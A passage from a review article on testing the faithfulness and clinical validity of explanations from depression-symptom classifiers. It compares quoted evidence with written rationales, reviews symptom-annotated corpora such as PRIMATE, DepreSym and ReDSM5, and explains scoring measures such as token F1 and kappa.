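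Hong and Roth repeated the Llama 3 test with DeepSeek-R1 as the observer. The chain of thought still helped most, with a gain of 17.9 points, while the quoted sentence added only 3.9 and the rationale after the answer 1.6. The quotation's lead over that rationale was 2.3 points, down from 13.7. They also trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three, using the explanations as extra training data. Only chains of thought consistently improved the imitation.

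### Asking one model for different styles

A model can also give the same reason in different styles. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two Tulu 2 models to explain their labels in three ways, with one word allowed in each case. They then edited the text as the explanation implied and counted how often the label changed. These are the shares for the larger model before any extra training:

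| Style | Sentiment | Sentence inference | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the most important word | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.185 |
| Blank out the most important word | 0.110 | 0.317 | 0.149 |
| Change one word to reverse the label | 0.303 | 0.243 | 0.049 |

A different style was most faithful on each task. The first two styles should score the same if the model picks the same word for both, because the model then receives identical blanked-out text, but on sentence inference they scored 0.177 and 0.317. Either the wording of the request changed the model's choice of word, or the scores cover different cases, since Doi and colleagues discarded explanations that broke the format or the one-word limit.

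They imposed that limit because a model that lists half the text will almost always pass. The limit also keeps scores low, since blanking out a single word often can't change the label. On 1,000 sentiment examples, blanking out the word the larger model listed changed its label 13% of the time. Blanking out the word with the greatest measured effect changed it only 30% of the time, so the model's choices produced a little under half of the possible label changes.

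Doi and colleagues then trained the models on explanations built from those most influential words. This raised most of the scores, and training on one style of explanation often improved the others. The models may have learned something general about their own decisions. That would help depression classifiers that need both quotations and rationales. But all three styles list or edit words, so the study doesn't show that training would also make a sentence like "The writer reports insomnia" more faithful.

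*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested whether listing reasons first makes an edit more faithful. Ten models labelled film reviews and pairs of sentences, then edited each text to reverse their own label. With the plain prompt, they were told only which label to aim for. In the chat-history condition, they could also see their original answer. In the rationale-guided condition, they first listed the words behind the label and then changed only those words. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and task, the results are:

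| Prompt | Share of labels reversed | Share of edits inside human-marked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Chat history | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Rationale-guided | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The study concludes that rationales made the edits look more human but less faithful. The first claim is well supported, since the rationale-guided edits overlapped most with human evidence in 15 of the 20 combinations. Support for the second depends on the comparison. Rationale guidance reversed fewer labels than chat history in 13 combinations but more than the plain prompt in 11, though it reversed the fewest in all six combinations with the three largest Qwen models. Restricting the model to a few listed words also made its edits smaller, and smaller edits reverse fewer labels even if they target the right evidence.

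Edit size can greatly affect the results. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to change a person's age or education so that the model's own income prediction would reverse. The edits worked 97% of the time on average, but many were much larger than necessary. When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, only 36% worked. A fair comparison of explanations therefore has to control how much of the text each explainer changes.

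### Keeping the quotation but changing its source

Other studies compare only extractive explanations, from different sources. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024, later revised to include newer models) compares words chosen by four language models with words marked by people and words ranked by two attribution methods. In one task, which resembles detecting individual symptoms, the models read the definition of a particular sign of forced labour, such as excessive overtime, and decided whether each news article contained it.

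Agreement between the words the models chose and the words people marked, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on short English film reviews. It was only 0.12 to 0.17 for "abuse of vulnerability", the vaguest sign of forced labour. Yet masking the models' words generally affected the prediction at least as much as masking the people's words. Human-marked words are therefore a poor standard for judging which words a model used, especially when the category is vague.

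The model-chosen words also outperformed the attribution methods, but the test favoured the model-chosen words. Brandl and Eberle sorted the model-chosen and human-marked words by their measured effect on the prediction and masked the most influential first. For the attribution methods, they used each method's own ranking. When they masked the model-chosen words in random order, the early drop was much smaller. The models' quotations evidently included influential words, but the test doesn't show that the models could identify which mattered most. The attribution methods also gave high scores to formatting markers, such as the one that opens the text, which may be essential to the computation but are useless to a clinician.

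*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) compared quotations from different kinds of predictors, which used a clinical trial's protocol to predict whether the trial would finish or stop early. Shen's own predictor looks for named concepts, such as a requirement for confirmed cancer, in the internal activity of a small language model. It adds a fixed weight for each concept present, so the weights account exactly for the prediction. A program then copies the passage where each important concept was most active. Shen also prompted two large language models for a prediction and up to five word-for-word quotations.

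Deleting the passages cited by the concept predictor changed its prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting the same number of random passages of the same length. The ratios for the two language models were only 1.4 and 1.2. For 37% of protocols, deleting the cited passages did not change one language model's probability at all. But when the task was to predict the number of participants, the exact link gave no advantage, and all three ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9.

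These ratios compare different predictors as well as different explanations. Deleting random text may hardly affect a concept predictor, because most of that text contains none of its concepts, and this would raise its ratio. A fair comparison for depression would need both explanations to describe the same classifier.

### What quotations leave out and rationales can add

Quotations are easier to check than rationales because a tester knows exactly which words to delete, so a false rationale may go unnoticed for longer. But being easier to check doesn't make quotations more faithful.

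Some influences on a label can't be quoted. Suppose someone posts "Awake at four again" on 2 March and again on 23 March. A classifier that reads both posts might respond to the three weeks between them. Quoting both posts would show the evidence, but the reader would have to guess that the gap mattered. Sun describes highlighting methods that score pairs of words or passages together. These would show that the classifier combined the posts, but not how it combined them.

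A quotation can include an explicit denial, such as "I'm eating fine", but it can't show that the writer never mentions food. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, a chain of thought included the observation that an Office of Western Medicine appeared in the passage, but the Office of Eastern Medicine in the question did not. This helped the observer correctly predict that the model would give no answer, instead of guessing a founding date of 1890. But in another case, a chain of thought led the observer to predict "no answer" when the model had answered.

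A tester can check a claim about absence by adding what is missing. If the claim in a rationale is that the post gives no physical cause for tiredness, the tester can add "I've had flu all week" and see whether the predicted probability of depression falls. To check a claim about duration, the tester can change "three weeks" to "three days".

Rationales can express more, but they can also add reasons the classifier never used and facts that aren't in the post. Model-generated quotations carry a similar risk. Shen could not find 16% to 19% of the language models' quotations in the protocols.

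Because the two forms have different strengths, researchers designed different systems for them. Select-then-predict systems classify from the quotation alone, so they suit tasks where a short passage is enough. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) tested the equivalent for written rationales, in which one model writes the rationale and another predicts from it alone. This approach worked less well on questions that required common sense.

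For example, one question asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. The human rationale, that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, helps to answer the question but doesn't replace it. On two versions of the common-sense dataset, models that saw only the human rationale and the answer choices had accuracies of 84.8% and 68.6%. When they also saw the question, accuracy rose to 90.4% and 80.8%. On sentence inference, where researchers had asked people to write self-contained rationales, accuracy rose only from 97.7% to 98.7%.

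Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore favoured joint models for reasoning tasks. They used WT5, the joint label-and-explanation format that Bao and colleagues later used with quotations, and tested in two ways whether the two outputs were connected. When they added noise to the input, the label and the rationale deteriorated at similar noise levels. When they removed words that were important for one output, the other also got worse. Passing both tests is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because heavy noise could disrupt two unrelated processes in the same network at about the same level.

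Symptom detection needs both designs. A system can safely predict a sleep complaint from the phrase "barely slept" alone. But if a label depends on how long the complaint lasted or whether the writer mentioned a cause, a short extract may leave out that information.

### Does the link matter more than the form?

In one sense, the link to the classifier is clearly the most basic factor, since an explainer without one can be right only by luck. But we can't infer from this how much each factor affects the results in practice.

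Changing an explanation's link to the model while keeping its form sometimes had a large effect. For Llama 3, replacing a random sentence with the most influential one raised the gain from 4.5 to 16.9 points. But Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own rationales were only slightly more informative than those of other models that had given the same answer, and Shen's exact accounting made no difference on one of the two tasks.

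Changing the form while keeping the link could matter just as much. Rewording the influential evidence removed most of its benefit, and quoting only the most influential word eliminated the benefit entirely. In Doi and colleagues' study, asking the model to blank out a word instead of listing it nearly doubled the score on sentence inference.

A good link may not help if the form of the explanation leaves out the useful part. Requiring a link before trusting any explanation is reasonable, but these studies don't show that the link has a larger effect than the form, because each comparison also changed something else, such as the amount of leaked text or the model under test.

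### A matched experiment for a depression classifier

A fair experiment would vary the link and the form separately while keeping the classifier fixed. It could work as follows:

1. Choose one trained classifier and 200 posts, including some that it labels wrongly. Record its probabilities without asking for an explanation, since the request could change the decision.
2. Have people who haven't seen any explanations write four small, natural edits for each post. Run the edited posts through the classifier and record whether the probability of depression falls by at least 0.20.
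3. Have one language model produce a quotation and a written rationale for each post, with the same word limit. First give it only the post and the label. Then repeat this after also giving it the classifier's probabilities for other altered versions of the post, but never for the test edits.
4. Show observers the full post, the label, one explanation and the edits. Ask them to predict which edits lower the probability by at least 0.20. Use different observers for different explanations of the same post.
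5. Include two baselines: no explanation, and random passages from the post of the same length as the explanations.

Showing the full post prevents the leak in Hong and Roth's test, because a quotation then adds no new text. In an earlier paper, Hong and Roth treat this kind of prediction as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. Asking clinicians which explanation they prefer would not replace this test, since *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found no correlation between plausibility and how well people could predict a model from its explanations.

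All the posts and numbers in the rest of this section are invented. Suppose a post reads, "Third week of this. Up at four every night. Skipped dinner again." The classifier gives it a probability of 0.90. The quotation is "Up at four every night"; "Skipped dinner again". The rationale is "Poor sleep for weeks with no stated cause." Both are eight words long. An observer who relies entirely on the explanation makes these predictions:

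| Edit | New probability | Large fall? | Prediction from quotation | Prediction from rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Third week" becomes "Third day" | 0.52 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Up at four" becomes "Asleep by ten" | 0.60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Skipped dinner" becomes "Cooked dinner" | 0.87 | No | Yes | No |
| "The baby keeps waking me" is added | 0.58 | Yes | No | Yes |

The quotation gives one correct prediction and the rationale gives four. A better quotation, "Third week" and "Up at four every night", would have given three, so two of the quotation's three errors come from choosing the wrong passages. The other error comes from being limited to quoting, because no passage shows that a cause is missing.

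With four edits for each of 200 posts, there are 800 predictions per condition. The totals might be:

| Explanation | Explainer sees only the post and label | Explainer also sees the classifier's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 512 correct (64%) | 600 correct (75%) |
| Written rationale | 528 correct (66%) | 624 correct (78%) |

Suppose observers are right 60% of the time without an explanation and 62% with random passages. Using information about the classifier then adds 11 or 12 points, while writing an explanation instead of quoting passages adds only 2 or 3. This would support the view that an explanation's link to the classifier matters more than whether it is written or quoted. Quotations chosen without information about the classifier would be only 2 points better than random passages, so they would reveal little about the classifier even if they looked sensible.

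The researchers should calculate the uncertainty in the 3-point lead for rationales by resampling whole posts, because predictions about the same post aren't independent. If the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1 to 7 points, the experiment would not have shown that either kind of explanation was more faithful.

The average could also hide opposite results. Suppose half the edits change a symptom phrase and half change the duration or add a cause:

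| Type of edit | Quotation | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom phrase | 340 of 400 (85%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Duration or missing cause | 260 of 400 (65%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |

The totals are still 600 and 624, but quotations are now better for symptom phrases, and rationales are better for the other edits. A developer with these results could show clinicians a quotation for each symptom and add a written sentence only for duration or missing causes.

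## How is an explanation matched to questionnaire items?

To measure clinical agreement, a tester identifies the questionnaire items an explanation refers to and compares them with the items clinicians marked in the same post.

A longer version of the invented post illustrates the steps: "I've barely slept since the breakup. I don't care about football any more. My brother feels worthless. I'm eating fine, though." Suppose the explanation is "The writer reports insomnia, loss of interest, worthlessness and poor appetite."

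### From an explanation to a set of items

1. Split the explanation into claims or quotations. This one contains four claims.
2. Assign each claim to a questionnaire item, or to none. Insomnia belongs to item 3 of the PHQ-9, loss of interest to item 1, worthlessness to item 6 and poor appetite to item 5. The quotation "since the breakup" would belong to none.
3. Find the words in the post behind each claim. Check whom they describe, what period they cover and whether they deny the symptom. Here the brother feels worthless, not the writer, and the writer denies having an appetite problem.
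4. Compare the claims with clinicians' labels. Clinicians who follow the same rules would mark only items 1 and 3.
5. Repeat this for many posts and score each item separately.

The claims about worthlessness and appetite stay in the comparison as errors, because a tester who deleted them at step 3 would be correcting the explanation before scoring it.

One passage can match several items. *Learning to Automate Follow-up Question Generation using Process Knowledge for Depression Triage* (Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) includes a post in which "I can't make myself leave the bed" counts as evidence of both tiredness and sleep problems. A language model can assign passages to items, but someone should check a sample by hand. In *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, Bao and Otero (2026) found that common ways of using these models had difficulty applying consistent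 criteria for most BDI-II symptoms.

A model can mistake a passage about someone else for evidence about the writer. Manduru and Domeniconi told their model to extract only first-person evidence, but it still chose "they get really violent" as a sign of agitation, from a post about children at a clinic where the writer worked. They therefore added a second check, in which the model rereads the passages with their source posts and answers "present", "uncertain" or "absent".

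*Symptom Identification for Interpretable Detection of Multiple Mental Disorders* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler rule, which treats a post as about its writer if first-person pronouns are at least as common as references to other people. The invented post has four first-person words and one reference to another person, the brother, so this rule would attribute the worthlessness to the writer.

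A tester should also distinguish symptoms the writer denies from those the writer never mentions. "I'm eating fine" is evidence against item 5, but item 7 is unknown because nothing in the post concerns concentration. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, 2026) tested three language models on labelling each symptom as present, absent or unclear, with a word-for-word quotation for each one present. The models' answer was "absent" in at most 0.54% of judgements, probably because people rarely list the symptoms they don't have.

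Manduru and Domeniconi leave an item unscored if the model finds no passage about it, but score it 0 if the model finds a passage and the second check rejects it. The remark about violent children would therefore give the writer a 0 for agitation, even though the writer's own agitation is still unknown. The item should stay unscored in both cases.

### Matching the PHQ-9, DSM-5 and BDI-II

The table matches the three instruments by content, using the numbering of each.

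| PHQ-9 item | DSM-5 criterion | BDI-II items |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Little interest or pleasure | A2. Loss of interest or pleasure | 4. Loss of pleasure; 12. Loss of interest |
| 2. Low mood or hopelessness | A1. Depressed mood | 1. Sadness; 2. Pessimism (in part) |
| 3. Sleep problems | A4. Insomnia or excessive sleep | 16. Changes in sleeping pattern |
| 4. Tiredness | A6. Fatigue or loss of energy | 15. Loss of energy; 20. Tiredness or fatigue |
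| 5. Poor appetite or overeating | A3. Change in weight or appetite | 18. Changes in appetite |
| 6. Feeling bad about oneself | A7. Worthlessness or excessive guilt | 3. Past failure; 7. Self-dislike; 14. Worthlessness; 8. Self-criticalness (in part); 5. Guilty feelings (DSM-5 only) |
| 7. Trouble concentrating | A8. Poor concentration or indecisiveness | 19. Concentration difficulty; 13. Indecisiveness (DSM-5 only) |
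| 8. Slowness or restlessness | A5. Psychomotor slowing or agitation | 11. Agitation (no item for slowness) |
| 9. Thoughts of death or self-harm | A9. Thoughts of death or suicide | 9. Suicidal thoughts or wishes |
| No counterpart | No criterion of their own | 6. Punishment feelings; 10. Crying; 17. Irritability; 21. Loss of interest in sex |

Under DSM-5, tearfulness is a possible sign of depressed mood, and irritable mood can replace sadness in children and adolescents. An explanation that cites crying can therefore match a BDI-II item, arguably match a DSM-5 criterion, and have no match in the PHQ-9.

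The conversion also changes how many items an explanation covers. An explanation that cites past failure, self-dislike and worthlessness covers three BDI-II items but only one PHQ-9 item. A tester should convert everything to one questionnaire before calculating a score, and should match items by wording instead of number. For example, question 4 in Gupta and colleagues' data is about loss of interest, while item 4 of the PHQ-9 is about tiredness.

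### Scoring the words and the items

Three measures compare an explanation with clinicians' labels for a post:

span recall = marked spans that the explanation matches / all marked spans

token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the explanation + marked words)

item-level F1 = 2 × shared items / (items in the explanation + marked items)

Measuring span recall requires a rule for what counts as a match. Zirikly and Dredze (2022), in *Explaining Models of Mental Health via Clinically Grounded Auxiliary Tasks*, accept a partial match unless it consists only of pronouns or function words such as "the". Under their rule, "lost hope" matches "lost hope in life". They argue that a clinician can understand the phrase from only part of it.

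Suppose clinicians marked "barely slept" for item 3 and "don't care about football any more" for item 1, which makes eight words in total. Four extractive explanations would score as follows:

| Quotations and the items they support | Span recall | Token F1 | Item-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "barely slept" for item 3; "don't care about football any more" for item 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "I've barely slept since the breakup" for item 3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
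| "since the breakup" for item 3; "don't care about football any more" for item 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| "barely slept" for item 4; "don't care about football any more" for item 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The explanation that quotes "since the breakup" has both items correct but supports one of them with the wrong words. Its item-level F1 is therefore perfect, but only six of its nine words are among the eight the clinicians marked, so its token F1 is 2 × 6 / (9 + 8) = 0.71. The explanation that assigns "barely slept" to tiredness has perfect word scores but links that phrase to the wrong item. Counting a span as a match only if its item is also correct would lower that explanation's span recall to 0.50.

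The reference labels can also contain the wrong words. Gupta and colleagues print a post in which "I could not afford it", referring to therapy, is marked as evidence of feeling like a failure. If a tester has only the yes/no label for that item, an explanation can pass no matter which words it quotes.

Recall alone also rewards long explanations. Zirikly and Dredze scored the ten words that LIME ranked highest in each tweet, but depressive tweets in the corpus they used average 13 words, so ten words chosen at random would often include part of a marked phrase. Token F1 is stricter because each selected word outside the marked phrase lowers it.

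A written explanation has no quoted words to compare, so only the item-level score applies directly. The written explanation with four claims cites both correct items and two wrong ones, for an F1 of 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. The explanation that quoted only the sleep complaint also scored 0.67, but because it left out one of the two correct items. Testers should therefore also report precision, the share of cited items that are correct, and recall, the share of marked items that the explanation cites. The written explanation has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, while the sleep quotation has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50.

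Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two sets of labels for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and weighted kappa penalises large errors more than small ones when the labels are ordered scores. The invented results below, for 100 posts, show why each item needs its own score:

| Item | Posts where the explanation cites it | Posts where clinicians mark it | Both | Raw agreement | Kappa | F1 |
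|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep problems | 20 | 20 | 14 | 88% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 4 | 4 | 1 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.25 |

For sleep, chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.63. Raw agreement is higher for slowness or restlessness only because almost every post lacks that symptom. Pooling the two items gives an F1 of 0.63, which does not show how poorly the explanations identify the rarer symptom.

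### Corpora that label whole tweets or posts

*Identifying Depressive Symptoms from Tweets* (Yadav, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced D2S, a dataset of 3,738 tweets labelled with PHQ-9 symptoms and 8,417 non-depressive tweets. The labelled tweets came from 205 users who described themselves as depressed. Four annotators reached a kappa of 0.83 on the symptoms. A psychiatrist settled ties and checked 100 tweets per category.

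High agreement shows that the annotators applied the categories consistently, but some categories fit the PHQ-9 loosely. D2S replaces the appetite item with "eating disorder", and one example tweet, "its good not to eat..", expresses approval of not eating rather than a poor appetite. The labels also apply to whole tweets. Zirikly and Dredze marked words in 105 tweets, but 46 of these concern self-harm and only one each concerns energy, concentration and activity level. That is too few to score the rarer items separately.

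The PRIMATE corpus of Gupta and colleagues has 2,003 Reddit posts, each labelled yes or no for every PHQ-9 question. "Yes" means the post already answers the question, because the researchers wanted to train a chatbot to ask only the questions the post leaves unanswered. Five crowd workers labelled the posts and initially reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67, which rose to 0.85 after mental health professionals reviewed the labels and suggested improvements.

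### Corpora that label sentences

PsySym, from Zhang and colleagues, covers 8,554 sentences and 38 symptoms of seven disorders, including depression. Three volunteers judged whether each sentence was relevant to a symptom, then whether the symptom was present. Kappa was 0.77 for relevance but only 0.25 for presence. Since 13.75% of the presence labels were "uncertain", the presence kappa corresponds to raw agreement of about 82%, compared with 76% by chance.

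PsySym is therefore much better for checking whether an explanation found the right topic than whether the writer has the symptom. Its "uncertain" label also combines denials, such as "I don't have panic attack", with questions, such as "Is it panic attack?" Annotators considered only the symptoms typical of each forum's disorder, so a missing label doesn't always mean the symptom is absent.

*BDI-Sen* (Pérez, Parapar and colleagues, 2023) is a set of sentences labelled for the 21 BDI-II symptoms. Three assessors judged 4,973 candidates and marked only 17% as positive, according to *DepreSym* (Pérez, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues, 2025). Bao and colleagues used positive sentences from BDI-Sen and PsySym as the reference for their T5 quotations. Manduru and Domeniconi had to search for matching text because the BDI-Sen files they used do not identify the post each sentence came from. Without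 the surrounding post, a tester may be unable to tell whom a sentence describes.

DepreSym is larger, with 21,580 sentences. A relevant sentence must concern a BDI-II symptom and give information about the writer's own state. "Even brushing my teeth is too exhausting for me right now" is therefore relevant, but "Low electrolytes can cause a person to feel low on energy" is not. A sentence can be relevant without showing that the symptom is present. For example, "I sleep well" is relevant because it gives information about the writer's sleep.

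The annotators in *DepreSym* were a psychologist and two computer scientists. In an earlier version of the paper, Pérez and Parapar (2023) report a median kappa of only 0.38 on the first three symptoms. The annotators then met to resolve ambiguities, labelled these symptoms again and reached 0.55. Across all 21 symptoms, pairs of annotators reached 0.58 to 0.65. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60, below the 0.667 that Pérez and Parapar consider desirable.

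The rule for combining the annotators' votes greatly affects both the labels and the agreement scores measured against them. All three annotators judged 2,471 sentences relevant, and at least two judged 4,531 relevant. Switching from unanimity to a majority raised GPT-4's kappa with the human labels from 0.38 to 0.57, although GPT-4's answers stayed the same. Scores for explanations are therefore comparable only if the votes were combined by the same rule.

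### ReDSM5

For *ReDSM5*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2025) recovered 1,484 complete Reddit posts from which the DepreSym sentences had been taken. A licensed psychologist read every post, marked sentences that supported or contradicted each of the nine DSM-5 symptoms, and wrote a short rationale for each decision. *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (2026) reports 1,896 annotated sentences in this dataset, of which 82 belong only to a residual category outside the nine symptoms.

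ReDSM5 is the most useful of the six corpora for checking both kinds of explanation. A tester can compare quotations with the marked sentences and written explanations with the psychologist's rationales, and can read the full post to see whom each sentence describes. But the final labels depend on one psychologist, so nobody can calculate how often another clinician would agree. The annotation screen also highlighted the earlier BDI-II labels, which may have influenced the psychologist's decisions.

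The psychologist found no DSM-5 symptom in 392 of the posts, although annotators had previously flagged them for BDI-II content. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the broader scope of the BDI-II. Under the mapping table, for instance, a post about crying or feeling punished can match a BDI-II item without matching a DSM-5 symptom.

Some of the 392 posts may instead reflect errors in the earlier labels, so the count doesn't measure how often the two instruments disagree. The psychologist also discarded labels that seemed wrong, and the most prominent words in these posts suggest gaming, fandom and hobbies.

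Recall is hard to measure for rare symptoms. Depressed mood occurs 328 times in ReDSM5, but slowness or agitation only 35 times. A test set with a fifth of the data would contain about seven cases of slowness or agitation, so one mistake would change recall by about 14 percentage points. A random split by sentence can also put sentences from the same post in both the training and test data. Splitting by post prevents this.

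| Corpus | Text with a label | Symptom list | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2S | Tweet | PHQ-9 | Cited items; marked words for 105 tweets |
| PRIMATE | Post | PHQ-9 | Cited items |
| PsySym | Sentence | 38 symptoms of seven disorders | Sentence and symptom; presence only roughly |
| BDI-Sen | Sentence | BDI-II | Sentence and symptom |
| DepreSym | Sentence | BDI-II | Sentence and symptom; whether the sentence is about the writer |
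| ReDSM5 | Sentence within a full post | DSM-5 | Sentence and symptom; contradicting evidence; written rationale |

### How wrong labels mislead the check

Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024), in *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, tested PRIMATE's labels for loss of interest. One of them, a practising clinical psychology intern, reread 170 posts and gave each up to three labels:

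- "mentioned", if the post refers to the symptom but gives no idea of its duration or intensity
- "answerable", if the post contains clear evidence of a loss of interest
- "writer's symptom", if the post describes its writer instead of someone else

For example, "I have no drive to do anything" is only a mention, because the writer may never have had much drive. A post is answerable if the writer used to enjoy browsing Reddit but says "now I don't even find that enjoyable anymore", because it describes a change. The intern also marked the supporting words so others can check these decisions.

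The new labels hardly agreed with the old ones, with a kappa of 0.09 for "mentioned" and 0.03 for "answerable". Of the posts with a "yes" in PRIMATE, only 27% mentioned loss of interest and only 9% contained clear evidence of it. PRIMATE also missed 42% of the posts in which the intern found a mention. Many of the false positives were closer to inner tension, an item on a different depression scale. In 18 of the 170 posts, the symptoms described were another person's.

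Suppose an explanation system cites loss of interest in exactly the posts where the intern found a mention. Tested against PRIMATE, it would have a precision of 0.58, a recall of 0.27 and an F1 of 0.37. A system that had learned to copy the crowd workers' mistakes could score 1.00, even though a clinician should trust it less.

Only one person did the re-annotation, so Milintsevich and colleagues could not measure agreement between annotators. They also chose posts on which their classifier had made at least one error, which might have favoured posts with bad labels. But these were 170 of a random sample of 200 posts, so this selection can't have distorted the result much. The study covers only loss of interest, which clinicians find hard to define. PRIMATE's labels for sleep or suicidal thoughts may be far better.

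*Large Language Models for Mental Health Diagnostic Assessments* (2025) describes another attempt to improve PRIMATE. GPT-4o marked passages for each PHQ-9 symptom, and three clinicians kept only the outputs they agreed with, with a kappa of 0.74. These passages can help a tester judge whether a quotation is acceptable, but they are less useful for measuring what an explanation missed, because the clinicians only reviewed passages GPT-4o had chosen.

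### Why a symptom in a post is not a score from 0 to 3

The PHQ-9 measures how often a symptom occurred, but most posts don't state this and the labels don't supply it either. D2S and PRIMATE record only yes or no, and ReDSM5 labels don't require any particular duration, frequency or severity.

If clinicians mark only sleep and interest in a post, and the writer had both problems on at least several days in the last two weeks, the PHQ-9 total could be anything from 2 to 27, because the post contains nothing about the other seven items.

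The BDI-II also uses scores from 0 to 3, but they rate severity instead of frequency. For energy, 0 is "I have as much energy as ever" and 3 is "I do not have enough energy to do anything". Someone who finds brushing their teeth too exhausting might choose 2 or 3. On the PHQ-9, the same person would score 3 if this happened nearly every day, but perhaps only 1 if it began a few days ago. A tester who matches a symptom across the two questionnaires therefore can't reuse its score.

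The number of posts about a symptom doesn't reliably show how often the person had it. Yadav and colleagues selected two weeks of tweets per user to match the period that the PHQ-9 covers. If someone complained about sleep on two of those days, a tester might infer a score of 1, but the person may have slept badly every night and tweeted about it only twice. Manduru and Domeniconi found that the number of passages was almost unrelated to reported severity, which is consistent with this.

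Counting symptoms has a similar weakness, because a post usually mentions only a few of the symptoms an interviewer would ask about. Chen tried a rule that labels a post as severe if it shows at least five of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. With the smallest of the three models, this rule missed 47 of 50 posts that experts had labelled severe.

Some researchers score sentences by the writer's own questionnaire answers. *Semantic Similarity Models for Depression Severity Estimation* (2022) groups sentences by the BDI-II option that their writers chose. Very few sentences belong to option 0, and some symptoms have none. Because the scores describe the writers, "I'm tired all the time" could get different scores when two people post it. For a comparison with an explanation, a tester should record only what the text can support, which is whether the writer reports the symptom, denies it or leaves it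 unclear.

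## How often do clinicians agree with the explanations?

In the study with the most complete record of experts' votes, three experts accepted 68% of a system's quotations on average. Clinicians who rated newer systems gave average marks between 2.5 and 4.3 out of 5. But the raters often disagreed, and in several studies they rated explanations only for cases the model had classified correctly. None of the studies tested whether the explanations experts approved were faithful.

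### Quotations from ten systems

In the 2024 journal version of their study, Bao and colleagues compared ten systems that label a post and quote evidence for each positive label. WT5 and WBART each write the label and the quotations together. Three other systems pair a classifier with a separate T5 explainer. The remaining five are conversational models such as GPT-3.5, whose prompt included 30 positive and 30 control examples. All ten are now several generations old. Quotations are easier to score, and Bao and colleagues also favored them because they leave a model less room to invent evidence.

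The positive posts came from BDI-Sen (357) and PsySym (752), and the sentences annotators had marked served as the correct quotations. The table shows token F1, which measures word overlap between the system's quotations and the marked sentences.

| Training data → test data | WT5 | WBART | Separate T5 explainer | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDI-Sen → BDI-Sen | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.45 |
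| PsySym → PsySym | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| BDI-Sen → PsySym | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.10 |
| PsySym → BDI-Sen | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.42–0.45 | 0.36 |
| Both → both | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45–0.46 | 0.19 |

On the combined data, WT5 had the highest score, 0.50. If a quotation and the marked sentence are equally long, a score of 0.50 means they share half their words.

Systems trained on one corpus did poorly on the other. Those trained on BDI-Sen recognised most of the positive PsySym posts but quoted the wrong words. Those trained on PsySym missed many of the positive BDI-Sen posts but quoted reasonably well from the ones they found. WT5 found only 35 of the 72 positive posts, and the 0.46 covers only those 35. Bao and colleagues point out that PsySym covers 14 depressive symptoms and BDI-Sen 21, so the systems trained on PsySym had no training examples of some symptoms.

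The low scores on PsySym may be partly due to its reference annotations. PsySym posts average 515 tokens (words or pieces of words), but annotators marked only about one sentence of 13 tokens in each. A post that long may well describe symptoms in other sentences, and a system that quotes one of those gets almost no credit. GPT-3.5 recognised all 151 positive PsySym posts in the test set, yet its token F1 was 0.11.

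GPT-3.5's results also show that quotation accuracy is a poor guide to clinical agreement. On the combined data, only 1.5% of its explanations failed to match the post exactly, but they overlapped little with the words that annotators had marked (token F1 of 0.19).

The fine-tuned systems needed more examples to learn to quote than to classify. Their classification F1 was above 0.9 with 200 training posts, whereas their quotations scored about half as well with 100 posts as with all 886. When Bao and colleagues added examples from DepreSym, the quotations kept improving until there were about 2,000. The contrast is less striking because their F1 is equivalent to accuracy here and 1,112 of the 1,335 test posts were controls. A system that labelled every post negative would have scored 0.83.

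### How three experts voted

Two psychologists and a speech therapist then judged 209 explanations from WT5. They first met to agree on criteria, and counted an explanation as relevant if it gave evidence of a depressive symptom. They accepted 73%, 53% and 77% of the explanations. The published totals imply this distribution of votes:

| Experts who accepted the explanation | Explanations | Share |
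|---|---|---|
| All three | 86 | 41% |
| Two | 68 | 33% |
| One | 30 | 14% |
| None | 25 | 12% |

At least two experts accepted 154 of the 209 explanations (74%), but the experts disagreed on 98 of them. Pairs of experts agreed 65% to 76% of the time. They would have agreed about 56% of the time by chance, so Fleiss' kappa is only 0.29.

All three experts rejected an explanation that quoted a writer who could not avoid thinking about someone's death. The quote was close to the topic of suicidal thoughts, but they decided that it gave no information about that symptom.

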